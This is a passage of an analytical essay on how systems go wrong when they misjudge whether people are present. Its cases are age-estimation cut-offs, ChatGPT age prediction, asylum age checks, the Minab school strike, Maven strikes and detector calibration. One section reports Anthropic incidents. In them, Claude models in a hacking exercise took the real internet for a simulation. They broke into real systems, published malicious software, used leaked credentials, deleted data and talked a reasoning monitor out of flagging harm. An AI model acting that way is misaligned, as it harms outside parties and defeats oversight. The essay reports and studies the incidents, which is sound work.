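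| Cut-off | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds stopped | 30-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 16% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 22 | 5% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

The burden of the buffer falls almost entirely on young adults. A shop can ask a 22-year-old for an identity card, so being stopped there is usually a brief nuisance. Being stopped is harder on someone who has no card or doesn't want to show one to a website.

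The measured results show the same trade-off. Raising the cut-off for Regula-000 from 25 to 28 reduced the share of 17-year-olds it passed from 2.4% to 0.5%, and increased the share of adults it stopped from 12.6% to 19.0%, with each age from 18 to 71 weighted equally. But even the best algorithm passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds with the cut-off at 25, about five times as many as the bell curve predicts. Real errors must therefore include some bias, or more very large overestimates than a bell curve would produce.

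Taking several photographs won't necessarily remove such errors. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The estimates varied from day to day, and averaging would reduce that variation. But six of the algorithms consistently overestimated his age, often by about five years, and averaging more pictures would not correct that. If the software overestimated a 17-year-old's age by five years, another three years of error would be enough to pass a check set at 25.

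A buffer can reduce errors in two groups while widening the relative gap between them. Suppose the software overestimates one group's age by two years on average and has no bias for another. At a cut-off of 18, it passes 63% of 17-year-olds in the first group and 37% in the second, a ratio of 1.7. At 25, it passes 2.3% and 0.4%, a ratio of 6. The absolute gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to about 2, but most of the remaining errors fall on the first group.

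Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that a higher cut-off widened the relative gap between groups in NIST's results for software that the German company Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With a cut-off of 18, 16-year-olds from West Africa were more than twice as likely as those from Eastern Europe to be classified as adults. With a cut-off of 24, they were more than ten times as likely. This is a reason to work on the software's bias as well as the buffer between the legal age and the cut-off. It doesn't justify lowering the cut-off, because the software would then classify more children in both groups as adults.

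### ChatGPT's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to predict, without seeing users' faces, which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company updated in the autumn, also lists the general topics a user talks about. The software's prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

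If the software predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and the promotion of extreme dieting, but the account otherwise keeps working. The prediction can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months without these limits may find them switched on.

OpenAI gives no error rate in either document. According to The Decoder's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified roughly 12% of minors as adults. The Journal put underage weekly users at about 100 million, so 12% would be about 12 million people. The error rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely.

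A 12% miss rate makes *s* equal to 0.88, but the dilution formula also depends on *f*, the share of adults whom the software mistakes for minors, which OpenAI has not published either. If about 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week, an *f* of 2% would put 18 million of them in the teen version alongside 88 million minors. An *f* of 10% would put 90 million adults there, about half of all accounts with teen protections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in teen mode and resented having to hand over more personal details to get out.

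An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, that OpenAI never receives either, and that age prediction stops once Persona has verified the user's age. A selfie-only appeal presumably relies on facial age estimation, so a 19-year-old would be more likely to fail it than a 40-year-old.

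Appeals can bring down *f* but do little for *s*, because an adult in the teen version has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old in the adult version may be happy there. OpenAI therefore can't tell from the number of complaints how many minors it has missed. To measure that, it would need a sample of accounts whose owners' ages it knew from another source.

### When to infer that a user is a minor

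OpenAI's published policy doesn't specify how likely it must be that a user is a minor before protections apply. The January announcement describes the model as estimating whether an account "likely" belongs to a minor, which suggests a probability above 50%. It then says that protections begin when an account "may" belong to one, which could mean a much lower probability. It adds that when OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience". A user with a 30% chance of being under 18 would keep the adult version under the first wording but might lose it under the other two.

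The threshold formula for detecting pedestrians applies here too. If leaving a minor in the adult version is four times as bad as restricting an adult, teen protections should begin when the probability that a user is a minor reaches 20%. A company could justify a fairly low threshold for a mild restriction that an adult can lift with a selfie, and a higher one for closing an account.

Tests of the system raise doubts about how widely the cautious default applies in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the American group Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes test accounts registered to adults. None switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot's replies acknowledged it. Either the software still classified these users as adults with high confidence, or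 the default for doubtful cases did not apply to them.

The result can't be converted into a miss rate, because test accounts may behave unlike real teenagers' accounts and the software that classifies accounts could have relied on signals that the testers didn't reproduce. It does suggest that the software gives little weight to what users say outright about their age in conversation. Some caution about such statements is defensible, because a user who types "I'm 13" could be a novelist trying out dialogue or a parent asking on a child's behalf. But the statement surely makes the user's age uncertain, and the default is meant for users whose age is uncertain.

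The same assessment found serious faults in the teen version itself. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, which received no alerts. ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. The Youth AI Safety Institute had confirmed that the accounts it used to test the teen version were enrolled in it, so perfect age prediction would not have prevented these failures. Better safeguards in the teen version would still not protect a 13-year-old whose account never enters it.

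### Judging the age of asylum seekers

Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* explains that a child whom British asylum officials wrongly judge to be an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and can face detention and forced removal. The opposite mistake can also harm people, by placing an adult in accommodation or a school meant for children.

The current procedure leans towards treating people as children. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from the ministry responsible for immigration, sets out what happens when someone has no documents and officers doubt the age they give. Officers can treat the person as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise the person goes to a local authority as a child, often for a longer assessment by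 social workers. Officers therefore cannot treat someone as an adult on doubt alone, whereas an online service can accept the birth date a user entered until there is evidence against it.

Officers still make many mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officers judged 1,885 people to be adults between July and December 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 17% of the people they judged to be adults in that period were later found to be children. That would be about 320 children, and there may have been others whose cases nobody reopened.

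The Home Office hopes facial age estimation can help. It plans to test Cognitec's software throughout 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027. It says that an officer will always make the decision, with the estimate as one piece of information among several, and that officers won't use the software when they are satisfied from the start that someone is a child. It acknowledges that even the best systems are off by about 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18.

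Lighthouse Reports found worse figures in NIST's data for Cognitec's software. With a cut-off of 18, the software classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in the immigration office photographs and more than two-thirds in photographs from the US border. Unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 3 years would misclassify about 25% of them, so the software must be overestimating ages, especially in the border photographs. NIST (2026) describes those as webcam images that often have poor lighting and turned heads. Photographs taken just after a Channel crossing may well be more like these than like the immigration office photographs.

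A leaked Home Office evaluation from April 2025 supports this. It tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best supplier's software, which may or may not have been Cognitec's, estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. The software's average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls under 18 from the region it was 4.6 years. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages British officials questioned in 2025. The evaluation included about 500 people photographed on first encounter, but the images were too poor to separate the effect of bad photographs from the effects of stress and travel on people's faces.

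The officers' 17% and the software's two-thirds measure different things, so they don't show that the officers are far better. Of the people the officers judged to be adults, 17% turned out to be children, a figure that depends on how many real adults the officers saw. The two-thirds is the share of 16-year-olds whom the software took for adults. If most of the people the officers judged were adults, they could have mistaken a large share of the children for adults and still have a figure of 17%. A fair comparison would require the officers and the software to judge the same people.

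A buffer is also harder to use here than in a shop. In the bell-curve example, software that decided alone with a cut-off of 25 would send 84% of 22-year-olds to children's services. They could not correct the mistake with an identity card, because missing documents are the reason for the assessment. The Home Office says a margin of error could work like the benefit of the doubt that officers already give, but its guide doesn't set a cut-off for asylum cases.

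Keeping an officer in charge may protect fewer children than it seems to. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told Lighthouse Reports that people tend to trust a computer's decision over their own judgement. Even officers who resist that tendency could be misled, because they will consult the software mainly about people who look older than they claim to be, and the software also estimates age from appearance. If a 16-year-old looks 20 to an officer, the software may well give a similar estimate for the same reasons. The officer would take the agreement as confirmation, although both judgements relied on the same misleading appearance. Error rates from ordinary photographs could therefore understate the errors in disputed cases.

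Cognitec replied that all the algorithms in the NIST test show demographic bias and that its own has low bias compared with software of similar accuracy. The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that when someone's age is uncertain, it would always treat them as a child until a further assessment, and that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests and trials independently. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the ministry's age assessment committee until it was disbanded days before the announcement, said the committee would have been "quite damning" about the plan. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that a coalition of refugee and children's organisations has warned of new risks to children unless there are robust safeguards.

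The trial could settle some of this if officers recorded their decision both before and after seeing the estimate, and the ministry compared both decisions with the result of a later full assessment. This would show how often officers corrected a wrong decision about a child after seeing the estimate, and how often they abandoned a right one. The ministry would have to report the results separately for girls, boys and each region of origin, since accuracy could improve overall while errors increased among sub-Saharan girls. The later assessment would still be an imperfect standard, because no method can establish a person's exact age without documents.

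## When a system wrongly believes that no one will be harmed

A system applies a rule about harming people only when it believes there is someone to harm. If it wrongly believes that nobody is there, it doesn't apply the rule, and the person it missed has no weight in the decision. Other perception errors don't exclude people entirely, since a miscounted group still has some weight and a child labeled an adult still counts as a person.

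A designer can't fix this error by changing the rule. If the system assigns zero probability to anyone being present, the expected harm to people is zero whether the rule treats a death as ten times or ten million times as bad as a delay. The error is also hard to notice because the system appears to operate normally until the harm occurs, whereas a false alarm causes a needless stop that someone can report.

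A system can wrongly believe that no one will be harmed for three reasons. Its sensors can miss someone who is there, as pedestrian detectors sometimes do. Its records can describe a place as it used to be. Or it can be wrong about its whole setting, for example by taking a real computer network for a simulation. A sensor that misses someone in one image may detect them in the next, but an outdated record misleads everyone who consults it in the same way. A mistake about the setting makes the system disregard everyone at once, and better sensors may not correct it, because the system can attribute the added detail to a better simulation.

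### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. News of the war had reached the school shortly before, and parents were on their way to collect their children.

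Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the building lay inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. The headline overstates the findings, because the summary lists three failures: reliance on AI, old intelligence and staffing cuts.

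The intelligence failure has the most detailed support. US databases had listed the compound as military for years, although a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

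The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for a year. A careful look at it could then have revealed a school, so the imagery's age alone would not explain the mistake.

The staffing cuts removed people whose job was to make that check. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Both the summary and *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) report that the team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

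Even a full team might have missed the error. Suppose comparing a target's file with a recent image takes 15 minutes. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour days for one person and three for ten people. The old team could have finished only if it had started before the war or checked the riskiest sites first, such as those close to homes and schools.

Reliance on AI is the least settled of the three causes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence sources and helps staff plan strikes. The Decoder says that it incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Erfan's summary, Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some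 Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that led to the strike. The new function shows that such a check was possible, but not that the lack of one caused the deaths.

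Speed can increase the number of mistakes even if software leaves the error rate unchanged. Suppose that one target in 500 has become a school or a clinic since the last update. On average, a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets will hit two such places, and one that strikes 13,000, O'Connor's total for the first month, will hit 26.

Several accounts blame people rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* does so based on unnamed sources, and Crootof (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. That fits poorly with CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, in which Cohen writes that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential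 Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency".

If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders had a reason to doubt, even without knowing about the school. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence would then have been relying on it for a warning that other systems had already given. Connecting the databases would have delivered the analyst's note, but it wouldn't stop commanders from overriding warnings to save time. The legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt also protects people only if someone acts on the doubt.

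### What the United States has acknowledged

On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. Days later Michigan Public (2026) reported, citing an unnamed official, that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the military was still investigating and never targets civilians. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

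Airwars notes that by June the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, but had not officially admitted harming civilians. In early July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. Later that month Trump conceded that "it is possible" old intelligence or a US mistake was responsible, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

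Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. Cohen found that the military had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the report was taking longer because the failures went back years. In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

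The government has acknowledged strikes nearby and a possible mistake, but not responsibility for the deaths. Accounts of how far old intelligence, staffing and AI were each to blame come from unnamed officials and journalists' reconstructions, and the full report could change them.

### Strikes in Somalia after Project Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to determine whether AI makes such errors more or less common, which a single strike can't show, by analysing a longer record of US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, and The Intercept published it in November as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, trained software to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. It reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson.

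The table gives Airwars' counts, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike added.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

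Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153. A difference that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

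A policy change further complicates the comparison. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted stricter Obama-era rules for strikes (The Intercept, 2019). Looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without the software. They also took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would remove that problem but leave few strikes from before Maven.

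The figures are consistent with AI having made targeting worse, but they don't establish it. They do count against the claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian harm. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. In one exception, a Central Command official said Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty there, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

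Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, during which Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software found the vehicle but nobody established that the people inside were civilians. Detecting a larger share of vehicles can then endanger more civilians, unless whoever receives the detections can also reliably tell who is inside.

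### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents concerns a mistake about the whole setting. The company was testing its Claude models by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

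In its first account, published on 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude had treated these systems as part of the exercise. In its September assessment, it withdrew the suggestion that this was mainly an operational failure. Anthropic now calls the models' conduct reckless and thinks their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

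In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that test new software in isolation, but one exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The library removed the software within an hour.

In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the internet was real, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. These copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had attributed 72% of the results to the simulation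 and had not addressed whether the other 27% came from a real system.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model didn't have to answer. But when the original took a position, it still chose "simulation" more than 98% of the time. It once wrote that a website's defences seemed like the real internet. In its next step it reasoned that publishing the software on the real site would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that it was "fairly confident" the internet was simulated.

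Correcting the model's belief did not reliably change its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without them. Only a line stating outright that it had reached the public internet kept it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

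A false belief therefore doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. A model that was simply mistaken should have become more careful as its doubts grew, but Mythos 5 treated anything short of certainty as permission to continue. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity also found weak signs of doubts that it did not write down, though the company considers those results inconclusive.

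An unreleased research model behaved more like an agent with a mistaken belief. When the exercise shut down its target, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other competitors' targets, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company. This was partly luck, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. When Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, it backed off every time.

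Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. In the fourth incident, which has had less analysis, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

A false belief about the setting can also mislead the systems that supervise a model. In Anthropic's tests, new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments persuaded the software that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

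In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the reconstruction, so the test can't show what they would do if they were wrong. The company was also assessing its own products, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

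### Acting when a situation may be unreal

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be slow to conclude that a situation is unreal, to consider how much would be at stake if it were real, and to lean towards caution. This advice is useful because Claude can follow it without first settling whether the situation is real.

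Asked in a replay for the probability that its target was a real outside system, Mythos 5 answered 5%. Suppose an action brings a benefit *B* if the setting is simulated and causes harm *H* if it is real. At 5%, going ahead is worthwhile only if 0.95 × *B* is greater than 0.05 × *H*, so the harm must be less than 19 times the benefit. The benefit here was progress in a test, and the possible harm was an attack on strangers' computers. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding despite the 5% risk, the model called its answer a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most, without comparing the harm with the benefit.

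Written guidance evidently isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. General principles learned in training may similarly have less effect as a task goes on for many hours.

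Excessive caution would also be a problem. A model that treated every exercise as real would be useless to security testers, who need it to attack practice targets. A list of permitted systems avoids this conflict, because the model may attack only the systems on the list, whether or not it thinks the setting is real. None of the prompts in the four incidents contained such a list.

Letting a model give up on a task also helps, especially before it has started building a case for continuing. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the research model could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. When the model had already begun debating whether the internet was real, the same option led it to stop within ten turns only 40% of the time.

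### Why the evidence did not reopen the question

In both Minab and the Anthropic incidents, there was evidence that people were present, but the original classification didn't change. In Minab, the 2019 note was stored in a system that didn't feed the target database, and commanders overrode the warnings about old data. Mythos 5 received its evidence directly and explained it away.

Confidence alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did. Suppose a system starts out 99.9% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The probability that the setting is real rises from 0.1% to 1%. A second independent finding of the same strength raises it to 9%, a third to 50% and a fourth to 91%. Even a very confident system should change its mind after a few such findings, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in which it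 could have come across them.

The calculation fails if the system's hypothesis is consistent with any finding. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same results as the real one, so no result could count against the hypothesis that the system is in a replica. The only argument left against it is that nobody is likely to have built such a replica, and both Mythos 5 and the research model gave that argument too little weight. A target file has a similar defect if it doesn't show when someone last confirmed that the building was still military, because an old entry then looks as reliable as a new one.

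One remedy is to set an expiry date on any finding that nobody is present. A target entry could lose its approved status after a fixed period unless someone checks it against a recent image. This would have caught the Minab entry even if nobody had found the analyst's note, provided that commanders could not waive the check to save time.

Another option is to give the evidence to a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier reasoning. The copies of Mythos 5 that judged each result in isolation did far better than the model that had already committed to a plan. Their 79% score doesn't measure false alarms, however. To measure those, Anthropic would have to show the copies results from a genuine simulation and count how often they called them real.

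## What calibration can and cannot repair

Calibration can correct the probabilities that software gives to the people it detects, but it can't supply a probability for someone the software has missed. A detector is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.80 are correct. After Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) calibrated a leading detector called Co-DETR in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, it still missed 22.7% of the objects in a set of everyday photographs.

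### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p* from 0 to 1,

P(the label is correct | the confidence is *p*) = *p*

where the bar means "given that". No test has enough cases to check every value of *p*, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

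ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 detections in three bins.

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points | 4 points |

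The last column adds up to an ECE of 9 percentage points. Even so, the average confidence over all 100 detections is 72%, close to the 71% that are correct, because the scores in the first row are too high, those in the last row are too low, and the two errors nearly cancel.

A moral rule that multiplies harm by probability can go wrong because of such errors. Suppose a car must steer left or right, and hitting a person would be equally bad on either side. The detector scores a shape on the left at 0.3 and one on the right at 0.4, so the rule steers left. If scores of 0.4 are accurate but half the shapes scored 0.3 are people, as in the table, the car has taken the path more likely to hit someone.

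Thresholds have the same weakness. By the formula for confusion costs, a designer who considers a missed person ten times as bad as a false alarm would have the car treat a shape as a person when its score is at least about 9%. If shapes with that score are really people 30% of the time, the car behaves as if a miss were only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

ECE is a crude guide to how much harm such errors could do. *Beyond ECE* (2026) objects that ECE counts a five-point gap equally at 55% and at 95% confidence, although at 95% the gap can mean that the software is wrong twice as often as it should be. For expected harm, the same gap can also matter more at low probabilities. If the software estimates a 50% chance that a person is present and the true chance is 55%, it understates the expected harm by about a tenth. If it estimates 1% and the true chance is 6%, the expected harm is six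 times its estimate.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the scores are informative. Software that gave every detection in the table a confidence of 71% would have an ECE of zero, but a car could not use those scores to decide which shape to brake for.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. One 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on a standard set of small images in 100 categories. A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%.

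Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*. Engineers leave the network unchanged and choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit labelled examples the network did not see in training. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident.

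With two classes, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. A score of 2% becomes 12.5%. The same class is still more probable, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. But the car's behaviour might change. If its threshold for braking is 9%, it would ignore a shape scored at 2% but brake for the same shape once the score became 12.5%.

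Temperature scaling applies one formula to every score, so it can't fix a network that is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another. It also relies on later data being the same kind as the examples used to choose *T*. That condition fails when a car drives in conditions those examples did not cover.

### Calibrating a detector

A detector has to locate objects as well as name them. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) therefore count a detection as correct only if its class is right and its box overlaps the real object's box enough. Confidence then represents precision, the share of detections that are correct, so 90 of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9 should pass this test.

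Küppers and colleagues want a detector's confidence to match how often it is correct, for bounding boxes of every size and in every part of the image. The detectors they examined were often worse calibrated near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears.

The table shows the calibration error of four detectors before and after a standard correction. Each study used its own data and criterion for a correct detection, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The last two rows come from *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions.

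| Detector | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Küppers and colleagues | 19.2% | 0.9% |
| D-DETR | Kuzucu and colleagues | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| PETR (cameras) | Beemelmanns and colleagues | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | Beemelmanns and colleagues | 15.5% | 1.9% |

The corrections are all simple. For Faster R-CNN, the team sorted the scores into bins and replaced each score with the precision observed in its bin. For D-DETR, Kuzucu and colleagues used Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the logits. Beemelmanns and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a rising, step-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies.

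Calibration error can be low overall but high for small boxes. Küppers and colleagues measured the error of another detector, SSD, separately for boxes of different widths and heights. Correcting by confidence alone reduced it only from 11.4% to 10.7%, while a correction that also used the box's dimensions reduced it to 4.7%. Children usually have smaller boxes than adults at the same distance, so they may benefit more from the second method.

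Researchers disagree about what a detector's confidence should mean. Kuzucu and colleagues want it to reflect how closely the predicted box matches the real one. In their example, a car's predicted box overlaps the real one by 48%. The usual measure counts that detection as wrong, so its confidence should be near 0, while under their measure it should be 0.48. Neither number is right for a moral rule, because an object is certainly there and only the box is inaccurate.

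When Kuzucu and colleagues calibrated D-DETR for a measure that combines precision with the fit of the bounding box, its calibration error for precision alone stayed at 10 to 11%, hardly better than before. A designer who wants to calculate expected harm should therefore check what a "calibrated" score refers to before using it in the calculation.

### People for whom there is no box

Calibration does not help a person the detector missed. Küppers and colleagues explain that they calibrated for precision, not recall, because a missed object has no score to adjust. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists three newer measures for detectors and notes that none of them accounts for missed objects either.

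Suppose there are 100 people on a street and a detector reports 70 boxes, each with 90% confidence. If 63 of the boxes each contain a different person, the detector is perfectly calibrated. The probabilities add up to 63 expected people, and the 37 people the detector missed add nothing to the expected harm, however heavily the rule weights a death.

A real detector can come close to this pattern. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a 2023 test of a detector on a driving dataset other than the one it was trained on. Only 13.2% of its detections were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Checking only the reported boxes would not have revealed the missed objects, because a miss, as Taylor and colleagues write, "leaves no trace at run time".

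For some missed people, the detector does produce a box, but its score is so low that the software discards it. This happened to nearly half of the pedestrians in one of the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. If engineers calibrated the low-scoring boxes and passed them on, a moral rule could take account of a 5% chance that a person is there. The calibration methods of Kuzucu and colleagues instead discard the lowest-scoring boxes before calibrating, so that these boxes don't dominate the correction.

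When a detector draws no box around a person, the software needs a different kind of output. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) presents a model that estimates how likely a chosen area of an image is to be free of objects. The network estimates how densely objects occur at each point. Adding up the density over an area gives the expected number of objects there, Λ, and the probability that the area is empty is e^(−Λ). If the expected number is 0.05, the area has a 95.1% chance of being empty. A decision rule can then multiply the remaining 4.9%, the probability that the area contains at least one object, by the harm of hitting someone.

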